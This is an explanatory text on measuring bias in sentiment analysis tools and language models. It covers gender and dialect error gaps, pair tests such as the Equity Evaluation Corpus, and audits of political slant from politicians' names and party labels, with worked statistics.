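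Thelwall trained classifiers to predict the rating, using equal numbers of reviews at each of the five levels so that a difference in accuracy between the sexes could not come from one sex giving higher ratings. For three-star hotels, the predictions of a classifier trained on 4,000 reviews by both sexes correlated with the true ratings at about 0.78 for women and 0.76 for men. The gap is small, but it appeared for almost every type of business and amount of training data.

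For three-star hotels, classifiers trained only on men's reviews still did better on women's reviews than on men's, so tools do not always do worse on the group that is scarce in the training data. Training and testing on reviews by the same sex often helped slightly, but doubling the number of training reviews helped more.

Thelwall inferred gender from first names and discarded about 70% of the reviewers because their names were too short or ambiguous. The remaining labels were over 90% accurate, and the few wrong ones would normally make the gap between men and women look smaller. In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), a companion paper on a dictionary tool, Thelwall again found men's sentiment harder to detect and concluded that men express it less explicitly.

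No later study of text seems to have found a higher overall error rate for women. The closest is *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task* (Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou, 2022), which compared models trained on women's texts with models trained on men's. The models trained on women's texts often did better, but the pattern reversed for some emotions. However, comparing training data does not measure which sex a given tool misreads more.

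### Language models

Smirnov and colleagues also tested nine language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All nine made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. This test was exploratory because it was not in the pre-registered plan. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to fairly small models (8 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model). They used a single short instruction that asked for a positive, negative or neutral label.

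Larger models may label men's posts more accurately, or they may be limited by the same missing information. Li and colleagues tested several older commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models matched the writers' own labels better than human readers did, with an average score of 0.40 out of 1. Readers of the same age group, sex and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models evidently detected some feelings that people missed, but the study had too few posts to compare men with women.

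No published audit seems to compare how well today's leading models classify men's and women's posts. If such a model misses 5% of women's negative posts and 10% of men's, testing it on about 430 negative posts from each sex would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

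## Testing with pairs of texts that differ in one respect

A pair test doesn't need the hundreds of reference labels that an audit of real posts does. The tester writes two versions of a text that differ only in a name, a word for a group or the dialect, and checks whether the tool scores them alike. If the change doesn't affect the feeling expressed, a consistent difference in scores is a fault in the tool.

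### How a pair test works

Suppose a tester suspects that a tool scores sentences about women and men differently. They write the template "My [son/daughter] feels [emotion] about the tax plan", fill in five emotion words and run both versions of each sentence through the tool, which scores them from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The scores in this example are invented.

| Emotion word | Son | Daughter | Difference |
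|---|---|---|---|
| glad | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| relieved | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| annoyed | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.01 |
| furious | 0.12 | 0.15 | +0.03 |
| sad | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The differences average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error is therefore 0.02/√5, or 0.009, and the average is 2.2 standard errors from zero. With five pairs, the 5% threshold is about 2.8 standard errors, so this result could be chance. With 20 pairs and the same average and spread, the average would be 4.5 standard errors from zero, well past the threshold of 2.1. This calculation, a paired t-test, uses only the differences within pairs, so the much larger gap between "glad" and "furious" doesn't obscure the result.

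If the tool returns labels instead of scores, the tester counts the labels that change. Suppose replacing "my young neighbour" with "my elderly neighbour" in 100 sentences changes 16 labels, 12 of them to negative and 4 from negative to something else. The label changes in 16% of the pairs, but the share of sentences labelled negative rises by only 8 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

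The tool should score each version separately, as it would in normal use. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English versions worse than standard English ones, and the gap was larger when both versions appeared in the same prompt.

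### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The best-known collection of such sentences is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) presented in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. It refers to people in 60 ways: 20 first names associated with African Americans, 20 associated with European Americans, and 20 phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother". Seven templates combine each of these with 20 emotion words, which gives 8,400 sentences. Four neutral templates, such as "I saw [person] in the market", add 240.

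Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the sentences in a competition for which fifty teams had built systems that rated tweets for valence or for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. The teams also ran their systems on a second test set, which contained the sentences, and learned its purpose only afterwards. This produced 219 sets of results. For each set, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race, with a Bonferroni correction for the 438 tests.

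About 76% of the systems gave significantly higher scores to sentences about one gender, and 85% to sentences with names associated with one race. Of the 36 systems that rated valence, 22 scored sentences about women as more positive and 9 scored sentences about men as more positive. For race, 29 gave more positive scores to sentences with European American names, and 4 to sentences with African American names. Most systems also gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness.

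The differences averaged no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one pair differed by 0.34. A consistent difference of 0.01, roughly the average for race on the valence task, would rarely change a label. If scores are spread evenly over the scale and the tool labels everything below 0.4 negative, lowering every score by 0.01 changes the label of 1% of posts to negative. In real data, the difference would affect only the posts that mention such a name.

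The systems without a significant difference weren't necessarily fairer. On anger, 12 systems showed no significant gender difference, yet their scores for paired sentences typically differed by about 0.04, more than twice as much as in the systems that did show one. These differences went in both directions, so they averaged out. Most such systems were also poor at rating real tweets.

Tests on newer models have found small effects too. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, tested four small language models on the corpus. The models gave slightly higher intensity scores to sentences about women, and the differences by race had no consistent direction. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) reports a small test of sentiment labels in which changing gender could alter the label but adding a nationality, as in "Indian dress", did not.

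In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study gave each model short introductions such as "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home" and 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, none of them about sentiment. On average, the models labeled the person "aggressive" 1.2 percentage points more often when the name was associated with Black Americans. The difference was in this direction in 18 of the 19 models but was significant in only one.

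### Swapping "old" for "young"

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote their own test sentences, but testers can also alter real ones. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers and replaced the word with "young". They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools and reported that the "young" versions were 66% more likely to score positive.

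That figure compares the ratio of positive to neutral labels, and it applies only to dictionary tools whose developers had validated them on material other than social media. For those tools, the published coefficients imply that 31% of the "old" sentences and 44% of the "young" ones were labelled positive. For tools that learn from labelled examples, the shares are nearly equal, at 40% and 39%. When the 15 tools were tested individually, only 4 were significantly more likely to label the "young" version positive.

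Some of the swaps also changed the meaning. "Old age is worth waiting for" is hopeful, while "Young age is worth waiting for" hardly makes sense, so a tool that scores them differently is not clearly wrong.

To find out where the bias might come from, Díaz and colleagues tested ten sets of word embeddings, a component of many trained classifiers. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, between 25 and 300 of them in these sets. A program learns the numbers from large collections of text, such as Wikipedia or Twitter, and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The differences between words' numbers also reflect meaning. For example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

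The researchers did the same with age for 500 common adjectives. In one set, "stubborn" minus "young" plus "old" gave "obstinate", while "stubborn" minus "old" plus "young" gave "courageous". They put the resulting words into sentences such as "The [adjective] woman went to the movies". The ratio of positive to neutral labels was about 9% lower with the "older" adjectives than with a control word, and about 9% higher with the "younger" ones. The experiment shows that the embeddings associate youth with more flattering words, and a classifier that relies on them can learn that association. The tools were not at fault, since "courageous" really is more positive than "obstinate".

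In a third experiment, they trained a classifier on more than a million tweets and ran it on 169 pairs of sentences. The average probability of a positive label was 0.59 for "young" and 0.52 for "old". After they removed the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word, the averages were 0.57 and 0.56. The bias had therefore come mostly from those tweets. Removing them stopped the classifier from reacting to the two words, but this does not show that it became more accurate on posts by older people.

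No one seems to have repeated the age study on the leading models of 2026. *BTC-SAM* (2025) comes closest. It tested 14 sentiment models and 3 large language models on sentence pairs written by language models. Several models mislabelled some of the age pairs, but the sentences have the same weakness as before. In one pair, an elderly man and a teenager each have "a new lease on life" during a European tour. The phrase suits the elderly man, but it would suit the teenager only after an illness. *BiasLab* (2026) found that nine of ten language models slightly favoured older workers in questions about hiring. Although this result concerns hiring rather than sentiment, it is a reason not to assume that current models share the older tools' bias towards youth.

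### The same tweet in two dialects

Rewriting a text in another dialect changes how the author writes, not whom the text mentions, so it comes closer to testing for bias based on who wrote the text. For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020), Groenwold, Ou and colleagues paid online workers to rewrite 2,019 tweets from African American English into standard English. The workers replaced the n-word but kept swearing that was not specific to the dialect, so most profanity appeared in both versions.

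The researchers mainly wanted to study how the language model GPT-2 continued each tweet, and they compared the sentiment of only the last five words of the originals and rewrites. DistilBERT, a small trained classifier that had learned from film reviews, labelled 57.7% of the African American English endings negative and 49.9% of the standard English ones. When the scores from VADER and another off-the-shelf tool, TextBlob, were averaged, the rates were 19.7% and 20.3%. These similar rates are weak evidence of fairness, because five words often contain nothing that a dictionary tool can score, and the averaged scores were neutral for 55% of the endings in both dialects.

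The DistilBERT gap is evidence of bias only if the two versions of each tweet mean the same thing. Native speakers checked 156 pairs and judged 90% of them equivalent. If that rate holds for the full set, about 200 pairs differ in meaning, which is more than the 157 tweets in the gap. Faulty rewrites could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if most of them made the tweet more positive.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) repeats the test on 17,479 tweets and six open-weight language models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each tweet in standard English, then translated that version back into African American English. To guard against faulty rewrites, the main measure includes only tweets whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers and got the same label as the original from the model under test. If the standard English version of such a tweet gets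 a different label, the difference is more likely to come from the dialect than from a translation error. Gemma 3, the most consistent model, gave a different label for 13% of these tweets, and Llama 3.1 did so for 48%.

The higher figure is poor evidence of dialect bias, because Llama 3.1 gave all three versions of a tweet the same label only 28% of the time. A model that chose among three labels at random would change its label between two versions 67% of the time. The percentages also count changes in both directions, whereas an estimate of overall opinion depends on the net change. The paper gives the full counts for one trained classifier, a RoBERTa model for tweets.

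| Label | Original tweets | Standard English versions |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Neutral | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| Positive | 19.4% | 25.4% |

The classifier gave the original and the rewrite different labels for 18.6% of the tweets, but the negative share differs by less than 2 points. The positive share differs more, which makes net sentiment 7.6 points lower for the originals. This fits Dorn and colleagues' finding that tools fail to detect joy in African American English, but Gemini may have made some tweets more cheerful when it rewrote them. Three native speakers checked whether the meaning matched in 2,000 pairs and agreed with one another in 91.3% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how many rewrites were faithful.

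Törnberg worked in the other direction, adding features of African American English, such as habitual "be", to 20 standard English messages that expressed confrontation or frustration. All 19 models labelled the dialect versions angry more often, by 15 points on average, and the difference was significant in 9 of them. Most of the name swaps had far smaller effects. But because every message expressed some hostility, "angry" may have been the right label for both versions. The models may exaggerate anger in African American English or overlook it in standard English, and a pair test without reference labels can't show which.

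### How much the wording matters

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) argue in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* that a test's result can depend on how the tester phrases the template. They reworded seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus in 40 ways without changing the meaning. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". Thirteen of the 40 rewordings led to a different conclusion about gender bias in the same RoBERTa classifier.

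Their title somewhat overstates the result. In 12 of the 13 cases, the difference only gained or lost statistical significance, and in the other it reversed direction. Men's sentences scored significantly higher in 28 of the 40 rewordings. The direction was therefore fairly stable, but a tester with a single template could easily have missed the bias or misjudged its size. Using dozens of templates and reporting how much the results vary between them largely solves this problem.

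Current models may be less sensitive to wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that choose among fixed labels, including a version of GPT-6 Luna, and found little evidence that the results depended on the original templates. However, these models were rating places, not sentiment.

Language models can also change their answers after any small edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports an experiment with medical questions in which swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer 15% of the time, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it about as often. A count of changed labels therefore means little without a baseline, such as the number that change after a paraphrase. An average of signed differences is less affected by this problem because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

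*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, shows how to set such a baseline. One comparison changed "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", both names associated with Black women, and another changed the gender but kept the name. The researchers also ran identical texts repeatedly to measure random variation. In a sentiment test, if the scores for "Keisha" and "Aaliyah" differ as much as those for "Keisha" and "Emily", the tool is reacting to individual names, not race.

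### When to start with a pair test

Swapping names tests for mention bias but not author bias. A dictionary tool with no names in its word list will always pass. VADER, which made more errors on men's TalkLife posts than on women's, could still score "My son is furious" and "My daughter is furious" identically. A tool can also pass by misjudging both versions in the same way. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) therefore calls the Equity Evaluation Corpus a "bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror".

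The test is most useful when the posts are about the group in question. In the invented example of the neighbours, the word "elderly" raised the negative share by 8 points. If an analyst is measuring attitudes towards elderly people, every post mentions them, and the figure could be 8 points too negative. If 5% of the posts in a study of the tax plan mention an elderly person, the same fault adds only 0.4 points. (Testers can swap politicians' names in the same way to look for political slant.)

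A pair test is also a cheap way to rule out bad tools before paying annotators, and to recheck a language model after an update. The tester should write new sentences, because a recent model may have been trained on published ones. To compare groups of authors, it is better to take a sample of the posts under study, have people who speak both dialects rewrite them, and have others check for changes in meaning. A large gap in scores within pairs would be a good reason to try another tool, but even if the gap is small, measuring error rates requires an audit of real posts with reference labels.

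## Checking the tool for political slant

People who measure political opinion usually want to compare rival camps, and a tool that treats the camps differently distorts the comparison. This can happen because annotators' political views influence the labels a classifier learns from, or because the camps use the same words differently.

Suppose annotators who dislike a minister called Nowak rate "Nowak presented the tax plan" as slightly negative, but the same sentence about a minister called Wójcik as neutral. Only the name differs, so a classifier must treat "Nowak" as a negative word to match these labels. It will then score every post that names Nowak lower, including posts by admirers. This mention bias distorts a comparison between political camps if one camp names Nowak more often.

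Differences in word use cause author bias directly. "Where is the justice in this tax plan?" is a complaint, but a dictionary tool that lists "justice" as a positive word will count the word in the plan's favour. If the plan's opponents talk about justice more than its supporters do, the tool will underestimate opposition to the plan.

### The Polish audit

In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (2025), Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues audited a classifier that their laboratory had built for another project. They had collected about 1.2 million Polish texts from the social media profiles of journalists, politicians, non-governmental organisations and ordinary users, and selected 10,000 for labelling, favouring emotional ones. Twenty psychology students who knew Polish politics well rated the emotions they read in the texts, including how positive or negative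 each text was. Five students rated each text. They then trained a Polish version of RoBERTa to predict the ratings. On new texts, its positivity scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.87, which most researchers would consider very good.

For the audit, the researchers took the names of 24 politicians from opinion polls in October and November 2023. The right-wing coalition United Right had been governing Poland. The researchers ran each name by itself through the classifier, then in neutral sentences and in political sentences. A name alone expresses no feeling, so an unbiased tool should score all the names about the same. The scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

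The researchers then regressed the scores on party and gender. The table shows how many points higher each opposition group scored than United Right.

| Opposition group | Name alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences | Name alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
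| New Left (left) | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Party and gender together explained 66.5% of the variance in the scores for names alone, 52% for neutral sentences and 66.2% for political sentences.

The last column comes from a second classifier, which the researchers trained after removing 459 texts that named one of the politicians, less than 6% of the training set. The Civic Coalition's advantage for names alone fell from 5.8 points to 1.6, and party and gender now explained 42.1% of the variance. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the annotations had caused a substantial part of the bias.

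The political sentences are the closest to real data, and they showed the smallest differences. If scores are spread evenly, a shift of 2.3 points changes the label of about 2.3% of the affected posts. Suppose 60% of one camp's posts and 20% of the other's name a United Right politician, and the rest name someone from the Civic Coalition. The tool would create a false difference of about 0.9 points between the camps. This is too small to matter for most claims, though a different tool or threshold could produce a larger one. The audit did not test whether the classifier made more errors on posts written by one camp.

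### Did the annotators' politics cause the slant?

The regressions had only 22 observations, because the researchers weighted each politician by the number of training texts that named them, and two were named in none. With five explanatory variables (four for party and one for gender), chance alone would explain about 24% of the variance on average. The original 66.5% (possibly a misprint for 65.5%, which appears elsewhere in the paper and fits the other statistics better) is well above that. After retraining, the figures were 22.4% for neutral sentences and 10.4% for political ones, no more than chance would produce.

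The two women in the sample scored about 10 points higher than the men for names alone, a larger difference than any between parties, but two people are far too few to estimate a gender effect. Party alone explained 48.5% of the variance. When the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the politicians, they got a fit at least that good 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for party and gender together. The evidence for a party effect in names alone is therefore borderline, although its consistent direction across the three settings adds some support.

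Removing the 459 texts shows that they contributed to the slant, if retraining alone would not have changed the scores as much. The researchers could have checked this by removing 459 random texts instead, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The removal also doesn't show why those texts mattered. The annotators may have marked down texts about politicians they disliked. Or posts about the government may have been angrier, and the classifier may have learned from correct ratings to associate the names in them with anger.

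Plisiecki and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by adding another predictor to the regression, the average rating of the texts that named each politician. This average predicted little, and the party differences hardly changed. But the ratings came from the same annotators, so if they had rated texts about the government lower, the averages should reflect that too. The weak result therefore also counts against the researchers' own explanation.

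The available information about the annotators' politics doesn't do much to show whether their views biased the classifier. In the preprint of the audit, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) describe sending the annotators a two-item questionnaire five months after the labelling. Fifteen of the 20 answered. All agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they choose. On whether the government should reduce income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five were neutral. Neither item was about political parties. Socially progressive annotators would be expected to prefer the New Left to the Confederation, yet the classifier scored the Confederation's politicians higher. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they disliked the right. This is possible, but a classifier trained on accurately labelled complaints about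 a government would show the same pattern.

There is better evidence that party names can influence annotators. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) describes an experiment by the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos and removed the party names. They then randomly added a party label to some statements, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and ten coders judged whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration. The Green label made a positive rating 22 percentage points more likely, and the label of the far-right Freedom Party made ratings more negative. Labels of the two centrist parties had no clear effect.

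Those coders may have expected Greens to favour immigration whether or not they liked the party, so a politically balanced team of annotators could still make this error. There is less research on how annotators' own politics affect emotion labels. *Personalisation and profiling using algorithms and not-so-popular Colombian music* tentatively links left-leaning listeners to more negative ratings of politically charged songs, but the listeners were rating their own reactions.

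An experiment on the Polish texts could separate these explanations. Annotators who had stated which party they support would label the 459 texts, with the politicians' names hidden from half the annotators. If texts about the government got lower ratings only when the names were visible, the annotators would be responsible for the difference. If the ratings were just as low without the names, the texts themselves would be more negative.

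### "Justice" and "equality" as positive words

The people who rate a dictionary tool's words can't foresee how every group will use them. Czarnek and Stillwell (2022) found an example when they compared age groups in *Two is better than one*. They searched Twitter for people who had announced their age in tweets such as "I'm 50 today", and collected 4,878,690 tweets by 3,573 users aged 18 to 78. For each user at each year of age, they calculated the percentage of words that two dictionaries, LIWC (620 positive terms) and NRC (2,308), listed as positive.

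Both dictionaries showed positive language increasing until about age 50. After that, it fell sharply according to LIWC, but according to NRC it kept rising until 65 and then levelled off. A psychologist who used only one dictionary would have concluded that people express more positive feeling as they approach old age if it was NRC, and less if it was LIWC.

The researchers traced most of the disagreement to politics. A program that groups words by how often they appear together found four political topics, all more common in older people's tweets. NRC's positive list included 187 words from these topics that people with low positive scores on LIWC used more. Among them were "president", "vote", "money", "justice", "equality", "democracy" and "decency". When the researchers removed the 187 words, NRC also showed a decline after 50.

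In *Love and hate* (2023), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the study, Stillwell explains that people often use such words to criticise a political situation. This is plausible, but nobody read a sample of the tweets to check how positive they were. The removal test is also partly circular, because the researchers selected words that disagreed with LIWC, so removing them was bound to bring NRC closer to LIWC. The study shows that the choice of dictionary can reverse a conclusion, but not that LIWC was right.

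Czarnek and Stillwell compared age groups rather than political camps. The same error would affect a comparison of camps if one camp used more of the words that cause it. That is likely for words such as "equality", but they did not measure it.

### Dictionary or trained classifier

Plisiecki and colleagues discourage researchers from using trained classifiers of the kind they audited, and suggest dictionaries as a less biased alternative or at least as a check. They argue that raters score a dictionary's words one at a time, without context, and that the words are not ideologically relevant. They also point out that anyone can read and correct the list, but acknowledge that dictionaries are less accurate and can have biases of their own.

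NRC's negative list includes ideologically relevant words such as "government", "foreign" and "liberal", so a post that calls someone a liberal gets a lower sentiment score whether the author means it as praise or as an insult. Dictionaries also score some groups' posts less accurately for reasons unrelated to politics. On TalkLife, for example, error rates are higher for men's posts.

The argument about transparency is stronger. Czarnek and Stillwell could find the 187 words and delete them, while Plisiecki and colleagues had to search the training data and train a new model, and still couldn't be sure what had caused the slant. But reading a dictionary helps only if the reader knows how each camp uses the words, because a word like "justice" looks harmless on a list.

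A simple dictionary is considerably less accurate than a trained classifier. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* (Plisiecki, 2026) compared several tools on the Polish texts. The dictionary's scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.57, compared with 0.88 for the classifier. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because copying the annotators' slant raises a tool's correlation with their ratings. But few of the texts named the politicians in the audit, so a slant of a few points on those texts could not explain such a wide gap.

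Plisiecki also tried a compromise, a model that receives the emotional value of each word and the sentence's grammar but not the words themselves. Its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When he repeated the audit, party and gender explained only 7.7% of the variance in its scores for names alone, but the scores for individual names varied so much that the audit could not rule out a party difference as large as the original one. Analyzing all the names and sentences together gave better evidence that the slant had shrunk.

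An analyst should choose between tools by their measured error rates for each political camp, not by whether they are dictionaries or trained classifiers. A dictionary is useful as a check on a trained classifier because the two tend to fail for different reasons. If they disagree about which camp is more negative, the analyst needs human labels before reporting either result. If they agree, that is only slightly reassuring, since both may misread the same sarcasm.

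### Politicians' names and large language models

A large language model can acquire a slant without any annotators, because some politicians and parties appear mostly in hostile contexts in its training text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the 200 Austrian statements to two GPT models and two Llama models, with each party label and without one. On average, the Green label raised the share of statements rated positive from about 42% to 56%. The Freedom Party label raised the share rated negative from about 33% to 50%. The labels of the two centrist parties also changed the models' ratings, but not the human coders' ratings.

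The models clearly react to party labels, but whether they react more than people do is less certain. The paper concludes that they do, comparing a 46-point effect of the Green label on the models with a 22-point effect on the coders. But the 46 points apply to a statement of average content, which the models would seldom call positive without a label. Averaged over all the statements, the effect on the models was 13.9 points.

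A party's name can be useful information, since "a modern and objective immigration policy" may mean different things coming from different parties. But a tool that relies on the name will tend to label politicians by their party's reputation. It will make the parties look further apart than their words are and miss politicians who break with the party line.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, ran a much larger test with real politicians. They took 450 sentences from European news articles, split equally between positive, neutral and negative sentiment towards a politician, and inserted 1,319 names into each. They then had seven models classify the sentiment towards the named person in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million labels.

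To measure how much a model's labels depended on the name, they calculated the entropy of the labels for each sentence:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of names that received a given label and the sum covers all the labels. If every name gets the same label, *H* is 0. If 80% of the names get "positive" and 20% get "neutral", *H* is 0.72, using logarithms to base 2. They averaged *H* over the sentences. All 42 combinations of model and language scored above zero, but this doesn't prove political slant, because a model that reacted randomly to names would also have high entropy.

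The models showed political slant in their average scores by party, rating politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more positively than those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Larger models generally labelled the sentences more accurately than smaller ones but also showed more slant.

The researchers then replaced the politicians with invented people of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the party differences disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The differences had therefore come mainly from what the models had learned about the politicians, not from how the names sounded. Small differences remained. The models rated women's names slightly higher and Russian and other non-Western names lower.

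Like the Polish audit, this test checked for mention bias. If every post in a study is about the same politician and the slant affects both camps equally, it would shift all the scores in one direction without creating a false difference between the camps. The slant would matter more when comparing how people talk about two rival candidates.

A model can also distort political opinion by labelling too much of it neutral. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three language models on tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which human annotators had labelled as against it. With a neutral instruction, Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% of the tweets as against, and Zephyr labelled only 27.9%. Even if all of Zephyr's "against" labels were correct, it found only 41% of the opposing tweets. The best combination of model and instruction labelled 53.9% of the tweets as against, 13.6 points below the human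 figure.

These totals do not show that the models favour supporters of abortion, because the larger side would lose more points even if the miss rates were equal. To establish slant, the tester has to compare the two sides' detection rates.

### Assigned political roles

Some analysts tell a language model to answer as a certain kind of person. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how political roles affect sentiment labels. They gave eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families 30 debate topics and asked whether each topic was positive or negative towards its subject. The models answered without a role, as a centrist, and in four roles that combined left or right with libertarian or authoritarian. For each model and role, they tried 300 versions of the prompt, varying the instructions, the order of the answers and the description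 of the role.

| Roles | Change in accuracy compared with no role |
|---|---|
| Centrist | −2.6 points |
| Authoritarian | −9.3 points |
| Left | −9.9 points |
| Right | −11.1 points |
| Libertarian | −11.7 points |

(Each ideological role counts in two rows, so the libertarian left is included under both "Libertarian" and "Left".) The small loss for the centrist role suggests that the other roles' losses came mostly from their content, not from assigning a role at all. The models' answers probably reflected partly whether someone with those politics would like the subject, instead of what the topic expressed.

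Left and right roles reduced accuracy by similar amounts, so the experiment provides no evidence that the models classify better in one than in the other. The 2.4-point difference between authoritarian and libertarian roles could easily be chance, because there were only 30 topics and each is worth 3.3 points. Using 300 prompts makes each model's average more stable but doesn't add topics. The experiment also doesn't measure how slanted the models are without a role. Still, the drop in accuracy is a good reason for analysts not to assign one when they want to know what a text expresses.

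None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, so an analyst who uses one has to check it.

### A check before use

An analyst can check a tool for political slant in four steps:

1. **Swap the names.** Take real posts that mention a politician and insert names from each camp, matched for prominence and gender, along with some invented ones. The number of politicians matters as much as the number of posts. If scores vary between names as much as they did in the Polish audit, about 18 politicians from each camp give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.
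2. **Measure the errors for each camp.** Sample posts by people who state which party they support. Have annotators from both camps label all of them, with politicians' names hidden where the post still makes sense. The sample sizes are the same as in an audit of men's and women's posts.
3. **Look for the cause.** With a dictionary, list the words that contribute most to each camp's score and read some posts that contain them. With a language model, try several neutral instructions and see whether the gap between the camps persists.
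4. **Work out the effect on the opinion figure.** Put each camp's error rates into the observed-share formula. If they could produce the reported difference by themselves, use another tool or don't publish the comparison.

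## Judging published findings about political opinion

Readers of a published opinion figure can rarely rerun the tool or relabel the posts. They can usually find out enough from the methods section to decide how far to trust a difference between groups, if they ask five questions in this order:

1. What did the researchers measure? Sentiment, stance and toxicity are different things, and a tool may score a whole post when the claim concerns one person mentioned in it.
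2. Whose posts are these, and how do the researchers know? Posts about women are not posts by women, and a group inferred from text will include some of the wrong people.
3. Which tool labelled the posts? It matters what kind of text the tool learned from and whether anyone translated the posts first.
4. On which groups did the researchers check the tool? A single accuracy figure for everyone leaves the error gap unknown.
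5. Could a plausible error gap produce the reported difference? If the paper gives no error rates by group, the reader can borrow them from the closest audit.

In *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs*, Shi and Morstatter (2026) compared tweets that name a woman as the cause of something ("Blame my trust issues on my mom") with tweets that name a man. VADER scored the tweets about women as negative more often. But people of either sex may have written the tweets. VADER also scores the whole tweet, so grief for a mother counts as negative in the same way as blame. Human annotators confirmed over 90% of the gender labels in a sample of 200 tweets, but did not check VADER's scores. Swapping "mom" for "dad" would be an easy way to test those scores for mention bias.

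### Women and men in the European Parliament

*Feminist voices, partisan networks* (Larrondo-Ureta, Peña-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) examines 122,972 tweets that 620 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) posted in 2022. The gender groups are unusually reliable because an MEP's gender is public information, although staff may write some of the tweets. The researchers translated all the non-English tweets with Google Translate, then labelled the sentiment of every tweet with a classifier trained on political tweets from Greece, Spain and the United Kingdom.

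| Share of tweets labelled positive | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 41.1% | 50.2% | 9.1 points |
| Tweets on equality and LGBTQ+ topics | 45.5% | 51.8% | 6.3 points |

Men's tweets were slightly more often negative, and the neutral shares were broadly similar. The researchers call the association between gender and sentiment modest, with a Cramér's V of 0.071 on equality topics. This statistic runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For two groups it is √(χ²/*n*), where *n* is the number of tweets and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if both groups had the same share of each sentiment. A 6.3-point gap in the positive share produces a V of only about 0.06 by itself, so a low V does not mean the difference is negligible.

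Women's tweets were rated positive 22% more often than men's in relative terms, and 14% more often on equality topics. Measurement error could explain these gaps, since sentiment tools missed more of men's feelings than of women's on TalkLife. The average bias attribution factor there was as high as 23.7%, for posts tagged "excited", so a similar bias could be large enough to account for either gap.

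The rest of the pattern fits less well. Suppose 60% of each sex's tweets are truly positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, and the classifier labels all the women's tweets correctly.

| What the classifier does with men's tweets | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels them all correctly | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Labels 15% of positive and negative tweets neutral | 51% | 32% | 17% |
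| Reverses 15% of positive and negative tweets | 54% | 20% | 26% |

Missed emotion in men's tweets can't explain men's higher negative share, because it would give men fewer negative and positive tweets and many more neutral ones. Reversed labels could explain it, and TalkLife's men had more of those too. But with these invented shares, the classifier would have to reverse about 23% of men's positive and negative tweets, and none of women's, to create the whole 9.1-point difference. A mixture of smaller errors could account for part of it.

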